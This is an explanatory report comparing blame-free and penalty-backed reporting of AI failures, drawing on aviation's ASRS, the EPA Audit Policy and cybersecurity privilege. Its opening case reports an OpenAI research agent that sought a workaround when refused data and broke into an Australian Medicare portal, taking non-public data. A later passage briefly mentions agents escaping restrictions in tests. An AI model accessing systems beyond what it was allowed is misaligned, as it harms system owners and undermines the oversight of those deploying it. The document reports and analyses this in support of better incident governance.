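# Blame-free incident reporting for AI failures and its effect on disclosure

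## What blame-free incident reporting is

Blame-free incident reporting, also called no-fault reporting, is an arrangement in which a person or organisation that reports a failure receives a promise, within stated limits, that nobody will use the report to punish them. Aviation has run such schemes since the 1970s, and researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence since at least 2023. The usual alternative is penalty-backed reporting, which combines a legal duty to report with fines or other sanctions for staying silent or for the failure itself. People still disagree about which of the two reveals AI failures sooner and more fully, and the debate is confused partly because they mean different things by "blame-free" and measure disclosure in different ways.

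A case from 2026 illustrates the dispute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, it turned to the portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

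At that point OpenAI knew about the breach, but the Australian government did not. Reporting it would let the agency fix the vulnerability, but OpenAI could expect anger, an investigation and perhaps worse. If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach might well have stayed secret, since no Australian security agency had noticed it. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Two weeks later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

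None of this proves that fear of punishment caused the delay. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is waiting because it is unsure of the facts or because it is worried about the consequences.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

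In this case, OpenAI was both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts the AI system to use. These are often different organisations. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool deploys it without having trained it. The distinction matters because the deployer may see a failure that only the developer can explain.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official usage varies. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts near harm as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the legal definitions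 and finds that the European Union's AI Act leaves near misses out of its "serious incidents", while California's law covers a few events that raise risk before anyone is hurt. The paper lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled. In the Medicare case, for example, the agent's failed attempt to get into the first health body did no known harm, so it looks like a near miss, but the attempt itself arguably crossed a limit, which would make it an incident.

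Near misses matter because they are so common that a scheme that collects only disasters leaves out most of the incidents people could learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

A flaw is a condition of a system rather than an event. Wei and Heim describe it as a hazard that becomes dangerous once circumstances expose it. The Medicare breach involved two flaws. The portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface, and the agent looked for a workaround when it was refused information. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such reports, which may help explain why nobody at the agency picked it up for almost 36 hours. Someone who receives a flaw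 report needs to patch something, but an incident report also requires finding out what was taken.

### What the promise can contain

A confidential report is one whose recipient knows who sent it but does not reveal their identity. If a report is anonymous, even the recipient does not know who sent it, which protects the sender better but prevents investigators from contacting them with questions. Recipients can also de-identify a report by removing details that would show who sent it or which organisation was involved.

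These measures hide the reporter's identity but don't change the legal consequences, as other promises do. An authority can waive the penalty. Lawmakers can impose an evidence bar, which prevents anyone from using the report against its author in court or in enforcement, though an authority that learns of the event another way can still act. A regulator or employer can also adopt a just culture, a policy that excuses honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate violations. Someone then has to decide whether the policy excuses the reporter's conduct, and the reporter usually learns the decision only after reporting.

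A scheme can offer some of these protections without the rest, so the label "blame-free" tells a prospective reporter little unless the terms are spelled out. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, bars the use of pilots' confidential reports for enforcement. But if it pursues the same violation separately, a pilot who filed in time can avoid only the sanction, not the finding of violation, according to the law firm Shackelford's bulletin *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. A European Union aviation rule, *Protection of the source of information* (2008), since replaced, kept secret the identity of individuals who volunteered information to EU bodies. It also barred governments from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches that they had learned of only through a report, except in cases of gross negligence or where criminal law applied.

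A voluntary reporting scheme is not necessarily blame-free. Submissions to the AI Incident Database are voluntary and open to anyone, but its public entries draw on press reports that identify those involved. A scheme could also be both compulsory and blame-free. Most near-miss schemes are voluntary, but Wei and Heim note that a government could make them compulsory, and they find agreement in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. OpenAI's email was neither clearly required nor protected. Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and the company still faced an inquiry into possible charges despite the email. A study that compares voluntary with compulsory schemes therefore does not necessarily compare protected reporters with exposed ones.

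### Learning and accountability

People want incident reports for two purposes that are hard to combine. One is learning, so that others find out what went wrong and change their systems. The other is accountability, so that whoever was responsible answers for the harm through corrective action or a penalty. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that systems serving both purposes are possible in theory but rare in practice, because the purposes call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme that asks the responsible party to report directly to a regulator will not collect many reports if the regulator responds with fines.

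The argument is plausible, but "rare" should not be read as "impossible". Wei and Heim support the point with earlier literature, including work by the World Health Organization, and the logic depends on how much the reporter stands to lose. Just culture itself tries to achieve some of both by not punishing honest mistakes, so that people report them, while still punishing recklessness.

With AI agents, the conflict also affects what a report contains. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) want reports on attacks against agents to include message histories, memory contents and records of which tools the agent used, because the cause may occur many steps before the damage. They also note that incident reports could be used in liability assessments, and that legal proceedings may need verifiable forensic evidence. An engineer trying to reproduce a failure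 therefore needs much the same records a prosecutor would ask for. A company that is only required to notify can comply without handing over any of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) addresses the tension by separating two kinds of disclosure. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to an authority after a serious event. It would leave most near misses to voluntary "information sharing", which it warns quickly loses value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion because they would be the ones protected. Accountability may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to US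 state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. This may be because the requirement deterred unsafe practices, which would be a benefit separate from anything engineers learned from the reports.

Purpose is one of seven dimensions Wei and Heim use to classify reporting systems. The table lists all seven and shows how each applies to OpenAI's email.

| Dimension | Options | The Medicare email |
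|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | No goal fixed beforehand; the government repaired the system and opened an inquiry |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Developer to the affected agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | An AI system acting against an outsider (safety), sent to a security inbox |
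| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Unauthorised access, with no personal data taken |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | No clear duty under US federal law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| What follows the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure by the prime minister, then an inquiry |

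Whether a reporting system is blame-free depends mainly on the last two rows: who learns the reporter's name and what they may do with the report. A government can set both whether or not it makes reporting compulsory.

### Protecting a person and protecting a company

A promise also has to specify whom it covers. An engineer who finds evidence of a breach may fear for their job or reputation. Wei and Heim report that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals stay silent, and persists even when reports are anonymous. A company worries about lawsuits, regulators and competitors.

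Protections that work for individuals do not always work as well for companies. Anonymity can hide one pilot among thousands, but it would be much less effective for a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because few companies train them and a usable description of the failure might identify the company. Protection for companies is more often a safe harbour, a legal rule that spares those who meet set conditions from a defined liability or penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that could give reduced penalties or immunity to organisations that discover violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

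Protecting individuals can conflict with protecting companies. A law that shields an engineer who bypasses management and goes to a regulator increases the company's exposure. A safe harbour for the company does not protect an engineer from a manager who resents the report. Had Australia promised OpenAI's security staff complete immunity in August, the company would still have had to consider possible charges. The aviation analogy therefore needs care, because the best-known aviation scheme takes reports from individuals, while much of the argument about AI concerns firms.

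### How to measure disclosure

Whether protection works depends on how candid disclosures are, meaning how complete, accurate and prompt, rather than on whether they are made. Promptness seems the easiest of these to measure, but the result depends on the date from which the delay is counted. The email came 83 days after the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had the event on record by day 54. Only the remaining 29 days can reflect reluctance to report. The first 54 reflect slow detection, which a promise of immunity would not obviously fix. The European Commission's reporting template asks separately for the start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

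The completeness of the disclosure is harder to judge. OpenAI said in its email that the model had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. That is a fair amount of detail for a first notice, but Fortune reported that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until officials held a technical briefing with the company on 22 September.

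It also matters whether the reporter or an outsider revealed the event, and to whom. OpenAI told the Australian government, and the prime minister told the public. Outsiders have revealed a large share of AI incidents in general. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who in 2023 proposed a confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, identified the media as the primary source of information on AI incidents.

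The most informative measure would be the share of real events that get reported. This share can sometimes be estimated in aviation. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported. Calculating the share requires an estimate of the total number of events, including unreported ones. For failures inside an AI company's own systems, that estimate would have to come from something like OpenAI's review of its agent runs, which an outsider cannot repeat without the company's records.

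That leaves the number of reports, which is easy to count and easy to misread. Suppose *N* failures occur, a company detects a fraction *d* of them, and it reports a fraction *r* of those it detects. The number of reports is then

*R = N × d × r*

If a company's AI agents fail 1,000 times, half of the failures are detected and a fifth of those are reported, there are 100 reports. The count doubles to 200 if the company runs twice as many agents and they fail at the same rate, if better monitoring catches every failure, or if a promise of protection raises the reported fraction from a fifth to two fifths. Only the third change is an increase in candour. It isn't safe to assume that detection is already nearly complete, because people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in one analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Counts taken from the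 press also rise when journalists become more interested in AI.

A separate record of harm helps show whether a change in the number of reports comes from a change in failures or in companies' willingness to report them. If reports of near misses rise while the injuries or break-ins that outsiders can count themselves stay level, greater candour is the more likely explanation, provided that use of the technology and the quality of monitoring have not changed much. A fall in reports after a heavy fine needs the same check, because companies may have had fewer failures or may have stopped reporting them.

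## Why companies keep AI failures to themselves

How many AI failures become known depends partly on whether companies disclose the ones they know about. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the 1990s. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when someone who has caused harm will report it to an authority that might never have found out. Their answer is simple enough to extend to AI companies.

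### The decision to report

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority examines people at random and fines those found to have caused harm. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays a smaller fine and is not examined. People in the basic version of the model are indifferent to risk, so they confess only if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If the full fine is $10m and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine for confessing can be at most $1m, a discount of at least 90%. The discount has to grow as detection becomes less likely. Kaplow and Shavell therefore argue that someone who confesses while the police have little evidence should get a larger reduction than someone who waits until the evidence is strong.

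An AI company has more to worry about than a fine. Adding the other consequences gives a slightly longer rule, under which a company reports a failure if

*s + c < pS + b*

Here *s* is the penalty if the company reports the failure, *c* is the other harm it suffers from reporting, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and *b* is any benefit of reporting, such as a regulator's goodwill. If the company doesn't report, *p* is the chance that someone finds out anyway, and *S* is the penalty if they do. Kaplow and Shavell's original rule roughly covers the case where *c* and *b* are both zero.

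Suppose *S* is $10m, *c* is $3m and reporting brings no benefit. The table shows what the company would do in this case, and how its choice changes when one figure changes.

| Terms | Cost of reporting (*s + c*) | Expected cost of silence (*pS*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full waiver, 10% chance of detection | $3m | $1m | Silence |
| Full waiver, 50% chance of detection | $3m | $5m | Reporting |
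| Half the fine, 50% chance of detection | $8m | $5m | Silence |
| Full waiver, 10% chance of detection, $40m penalty for concealment | $3m | $4m | Reporting |
| Full waiver, 10% chance of detection, other costs of only $0.5m | $0.5m | $1m | Reporting |

In the first row, the company does better by staying silent, even though it would pay no fine for disclosing. With these figures, a waiver is enough only if the chance of detection is above 30%. Below that, a government has to make detection more likely, punish concealment more heavily or reduce the other costs of disclosure. A regulator can only partly reduce those costs, because it can't stop customers from suing or investors from selling their shares.

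Those other costs can be large. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) summarises a study of fraud investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2002 and 2005, including some that the agency closed without taking action. Companies that disclosed an investigation saw their share prices fall, and often fired their chief executives, even when they turned out not to be guilty. These companies may have differed from those that kept quiet, so disclosure may not explain the whole loss. The firings also suggest a problem with treating a company as a single decision-maker, as the formula does. A chief executive who expects to be fired after disclosure may prefer silence even when reporting would cost the company less.

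The calculation above slightly overstates the case for silence, because customers can also sue a company whose hidden failure comes out. If exposure brings the same $3m of other costs on top of the $10m penalty, the expected cost of silence is *p* × $13m, and a waiver is enough to make disclosure less expensive once the chance of detection passes about 23%. At a 10% chance, silence still has the lower expected cost, $1.3m compared with $3m for disclosure.

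Waiving the whole fine also gives companies less reason to prevent failures. At a 50% chance of detection, a company without a waiver expects a failure to cost it $5m, but with a full waiver it reports and pays only $3m. A reduced fine of just under $2m would still make reporting cheaper than silence and would keep the total close to $5m. Kaplow and Shavell choose the reduced fine in their model because it equals the fine that people would otherwise expect to pay, so more people confess without more of them causing harm. At a 10% chance of detection and $3m of other costs, reporting would cost a company more than it expects to lose by staying silent, even with no fine.

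People often don't report their own violations, and Kaplow and Shavell attribute this partly to penalty reductions for self-reporting that are too small given how unlikely detection is. Some people also underestimate the risk or don't realise they have done anything wrong, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Others know they are unusually unlikely to be caught, and AI developers are often in this position. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, there are witnesses and a police report, but if an agent escapes its restrictions during an internal test and a monitor stops it, the only records may be on the developer's own servers. By this reasoning, we would expect companies to report the failures that outsiders can see and keep quiet about near misses.

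OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach is a partial counterexample, since no Australian security agency had noticed the break-in. The company may have thought that an employee or a later investigation would expose it, and that the penalty for hiding it would be much worse. It may also have wanted the agency to repair the portal, or thought that it ought to report the breach. The formula is only a way of organising the question, because it can fit any of these motives by adjusting *p*, *S* or *b*, and nobody outside a company knows what values its managers have in mind.

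### How hard to look and how much to write

The formula assumes that the company already knows about the failure. But a company first has to decide how hard to look for failures, and what it learns can increase its legal exposure. Suppose the law doubles the $10m penalty for a company that knew about a failure and hid it. At a 10% chance of detection, a company that never looks expects to pay $1m. One that looks and finds the failure can report it, at a cost of $3m even with a full waiver, or hide it, at an expected cost of $2m. Either way, it expects to pay more than if it had never looked, even before counting the cost of monitoring. The doubled penalty therefore discourages companies from looking, though they may still do so because an engineer who finds a fault can fix it before it does more damage.

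Economists who have studied self-auditing point out that regulators want firms to test themselves and fix what they find, but that ordinary fines can fail to encourage testing. One proposed remedy is to base the fine on how much effort the firm put into testing. Regulators can seldom observe this effort directly, so they would have to infer it from how the violation was discovered, whether the firm disclosed it and what the firm did to correct it. This would matter for AI agents because a developer that reviews billions of runs will find failures that a less careful competitor never sees.

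A company that reports an AI failure has to decide how much to disclose, because details that help engineers can also help an opponent in court. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may show when the company discovered the failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. In voluntary guidance published in October 2026, three US agencies nevertheless ask developers for root-cause analyses and after-action reports, the documents most likely to contain such details.

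### Discovery and the written record

Plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal incident reports through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents. This includes reports the company never published or submitted to anyone. An engineer's honest account of why a safeguard failed, written only for colleagues, can become evidence that the company was negligent.

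Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks companies have not contributed to it because of the legal risk. He had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own incidents. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped. He explained that someone who sues for damages has to show harm, so a company that compiles a list of its AI incidents may be gathering evidence for its opponents. McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

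Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues" instead of incident reports, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These can help engineers without anyone having to call an event a harm. The different name probably offers limited legal protection, since a plaintiff can demand bug reports too. But bug reports are less likely to include who was hurt or who was responsible, which also makes them less useful to other companies.

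McGregor's explanation is based on years of conversations with people in the field, not a survey, and other explanations fit the same facts. The database cannot waive fines and offers contributors little in return, so the formula would predict few contributions even if lawsuits were rare. Preparing an account for outsiders also takes staff time. The legal explanation is still plausible because it accounts for companies' reluctance to write things down at all, as well as their reluctance to share.

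He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Cybersecurity offers some evidence of what can go wrong when lawyers manage such records. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that people prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Both can cover the work of outside technical investigators hired by a lawyer, so lawyers often run the response to a breach.

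To find out how this affects investigations, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They held 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview, and one took notes instead of recording because early participants had been uncomfortable with being recorded. The researchers then sent a summary of their findings to all the interviewees and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

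All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Many lawyers blamed two 2020 court decisions, involving the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's, which left them less confident that judges would protect such reports from disclosure. One recalled that about three-quarters of breaches produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

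When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped draft it. One lawyer's instruction was "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to avoid written recommendations, since a client that carried out only three of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. Many lawyers gave the advice orally instead and thought that was enough. Investigators objected that lawyers made mistakes when relaying technical advice, that staff who heard it might leave, and that IT departments found it harder to get money for repairs without a document to point to.

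The surviving reports also include too few of the worst cases. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when a company had good security and suffered a breach anyway, and less willing when the investigation had revealed serious negligence. Lawyers often refuse to share written findings with regulators for fear of losing their legal protection in a later lawsuit. A regulator's promise not to punish would not remove that fear, since the lawyers are worried mainly about private plaintiffs.

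Their fear has some basis. Courts ordered companies to hand over cyber consultants' materials in nine of twelve cases since 2015, according to Jenner & Block's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*. The companies that kept their materials secret had set up two separate investigations, one to assist the lawyers and one to repair the breach. Running two investigations is expensive, and most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said it was not common practice. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* also describes some courts as sceptical that privilege covers forensic reports.

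The interviews are less clear about whether legal risk stops companies from looking for problems. Some lawyers said they toned down security assessments done before any breach, or kept a damning one in draft. But most participants thought the lack of legal privilege seldom stopped companies from testing their defences, because the benefit of preventing an attack was much greater than the risk that a document would come up in court. If AI companies behave similarly, the threat of legal discovery will weaken their written records more than their efforts to find problems.

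Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't interview companies' general counsel, who might describe the same choices differently. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a company that hackers break into is at least partly a victim, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system is the obvious defendant. The developer's lawyers may therefore be even more cautious. On the other hand, if the company keeps its logs, they may record what an AI agent did even when nobody writes a report, though they are less likely to record why staff thought the agent was safe to run.

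Schwarcz and colleagues propose that a breach should automatically make the investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer is in charge, but that companies should have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Plaintiffs could then learn what happened without engineers having to fear the consequences of their conclusions.

### What companies did when offered leniency

Environmental regulation allows a more direct test of the formula. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for facilities that find a violation through their own checks, disclose it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The programme, called the Audit Policy, excludes recent repeat violations and any that caused serious actual harm. Between 1997 and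 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities used it to disclose violations ranging from incorrect paperwork to illegal shipments of hazardous waste.

Because the same leniency applied to everyone who met the conditions, the formula predicts disclosures mainly from facilities that expected inspectors to catch them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to come forward if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. Some of that scrutiny came with an explicit warning. For example, the EPA told small steel mills that they could fix problems before the agency and the states began inspecting more mills.

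*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reviews this and similar studies and concludes that companies are most likely to confess when they fear getting caught. It cites another study, by Stretesky and Gabriel, which found more self-disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. However, other research on the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use. Fear is also not the only possible explanation for the association. An inspection may prompt managers to look harder and find violations they did not know about, or inspectors may visit the facilities that have the most to disclose.

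A promise of leniency may also attract reports of minor problems rather than serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose work Toffel and Short discuss, suggested that firms did not use the Audit Policy to disclose significant violations because it was a bad deal for them. This fits the formula too, since a minor violation brings little bad publicity and few lawsuits, so a waiver can be enough to make disclosure worthwhile. A serious violation brings much more of both, and the EPA cannot waive either.

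*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities that disclosed their own violations went on to behave better. It compared 688 such facilities with others that did not disclose, in a sample of 19,986, matching them by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than predicted from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often, which is a real example of the benefit *b* in the formula, although the EPA had never promised it.

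Accidental releases and inspections each fell by about 23% at facilities with clean recent records, but neither changed significantly at facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action. The release figures came from the facilities' own reports to the EPA, so some of the improvement could in principle be underreporting. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that disclosing facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that they had earned the lighter scrutiny.

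The evidence from financial misconduct is more mixed. *Coming Forward* studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected their published earnings after wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this under informal social pressure from other firms in their industry, and less likely to in response to formal regulatory sanctions. Sanctions may have discouraged corrections because these companies had no equivalent of the EPA's waiver, so tougher sanctions increased the expected penalty for admitting the problem as well as for hiding it. If that is right, enforcement encourages disclosure only where a company that comes forward can expect clearly better treatment than one that gets caught. The effect of other firms also suggests that an AI company might find it easier to admit a failure once its competitors have admitted theirs.

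These studies give little reason to expect leniency to increase disclosure much when a failure is unlikely to be detected. Factory managers knew the EPA could send inspectors. If an AI developer's agents misbehave on the developer's own servers, outsiders may have no comparable way to find out, and a waiver alone would leave the company in the first row of the table. Audits, access to logs and protection for employees who speak up could raise the chance of detection, while limits on the use of reports in private lawsuits would reduce the legal risk of reporting. A waiver is more likely to work by itself when an agent enters someone else's system, because the victim may have a record of the intrusion.

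## How a confidential reporting scheme works, from filing to published lesson

The EPA's Audit Policy asks companies to report their violations to the agency that could fine them, whereas pilots in the United States can report their mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, instead of to their regulator, the FAA. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the best-known blame-free scheme, since 1976 with funding from the FAA. It took on the scheme because pilots had not trusted the FAA's own version.

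### The regulator's own version

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, the United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal reporting programme and United warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

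The FAA opened a national safety reporting programme in May 1975. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, unless the case involved recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident. But the reports went to the FAA, which also disciplined pilots. People who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law".

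Pilots and their organisations were suspicious of the FAA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces some of this suspicion to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data they provided. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the official chronology quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). In August 1975 the FAA agreed to give the job to NASA, a research organisation with no power to punish pilots, and the new system opened on 15 April 1976.

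*NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The waiver still covered everyone involved in an incident and the basic deadline was still five days, so the main change was who received the reports. The FAA had also won over the main aviation organisations, partly by agreeing to delete the names of airlines and aircraft models. Eisenbraun gives no count for the earlier programme and describes the flow of information only as light. That programme had also been open for less than four months when the FAA agreed to hand it over. Still, the episode suggests that a generous waiver is not enough if people distrust whoever receives the report.

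### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a clearance, descends too low and climbs back before anyone is hurt. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, and sends it to NASA. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions of the form. The form includes an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report. This pilot's report describes neither a crime nor an accident, so NASA keeps it.

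Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, decide how urgent the report is and whether it needs closer study. If the controller has also reported the event, the analysts combine the two accounts in one record. An analyst may call the pilot to ask, for example, how the controller worded the clearance. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters.

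Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) don't call anyone other than the reporter to check the story. Reynard, who was then director of ASRS, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that its mandate prohibits this and that it lacks the resources to investigate. An ASRS report is therefore one person's account, unless someone else reports the same event.

Once the analysts have finished with the strip, NASA returns it with a date stamp to the pilot, who can use it later to prove when the report was filed. NASA keeps no copy. Analysts also remove the names of people and companies and other identifying details from the narrative, and NASA destroys the original. The report is confidential at first so that analysts can ask questions, then made anonymous so that they don't build up a file of names that someone could leak or demand in court.

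If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles International Airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway's edge. NASA can't order anyone to act. It sent 130 alerts in the first quarter of the scheme and received 108 responses, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not demand or monitor repairs because even a subtle appearance of bias could discourage people from reporting.

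Few reports lead to an alert. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued just over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports are still useful to researchers, and NASA puts some in a searchable public database. NASA categorises every report but does not analyse them all in depth. In 2000, the newsletter Air Safety Week reported that only about 30% of the 35,000 reports arriving each year reached the database, because the staff could not handle the rest. Choosing which reports to leave out is hard. Reynard wrote that reports that looked trivial in isolation sometimes helped to reveal a serious problem.

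The pilot's account may also appear in CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin that NASA has published since 1979. It prints excerpts from reports and the lessons other crews can take from them. A similar bulletin could have helped a TWA pilot in the six weeks before the Dulles crash.

### The exact terms of protection

The pilot in this example has an evidence bar and may also qualify for a waiver. The evidence bar is in a federal regulation, section 91.25, under the heading FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. It prevents the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The waiver is in a circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The agency will not impose a fine or suspend a pilot's certificate if:

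- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule loses the waiver of penalties, but the FAA still cannot use the pilot's report as evidence and would have to prove its case from other sources. If the report concerns a crime or an accident, the pilot loses both protections, as well as confidentiality.

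The waiver does not prevent a finding of violation, and a pilot found in violation within the previous five years can't use it. That pilot can still file reports, and the bar on using them as evidence still applies. Under the circular, an ASRS report doesn't replace any other report the law requires.

Many of these terms come from a dispute in 1979, when the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. Bond complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324 such actions. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that the FAA was partly to blame. In about 28% of the halted cases, the agency had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

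In the compromise that followed, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report. The agency could now continue an investigation after learning that a report existed, and it wrote the ban on using reports as evidence into regulation. Reynard thought keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme.

The formula from the previous section helps explain why pilots file. Reporting to NASA does not alert the FAA, so the chance of detection, *p*, stays the same. If the FAA finds out another way, having filed may spare the pilot a fine or suspension. As long as the form takes little effort, filing makes sense even when detection is unlikely. By contrast, a company that confesses directly to its regulator raises the chance of detection to 100%.

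Self-protection can't explain all of the reports, however. According to a study that Eisenbraun cites, only about 3% dealt with enforcement matters. Some of the other reporters may have been unsure whether they had broken a rule and filed just in case, but many probably wanted someone to fix a problem.

### A duty to report and a legal privilege

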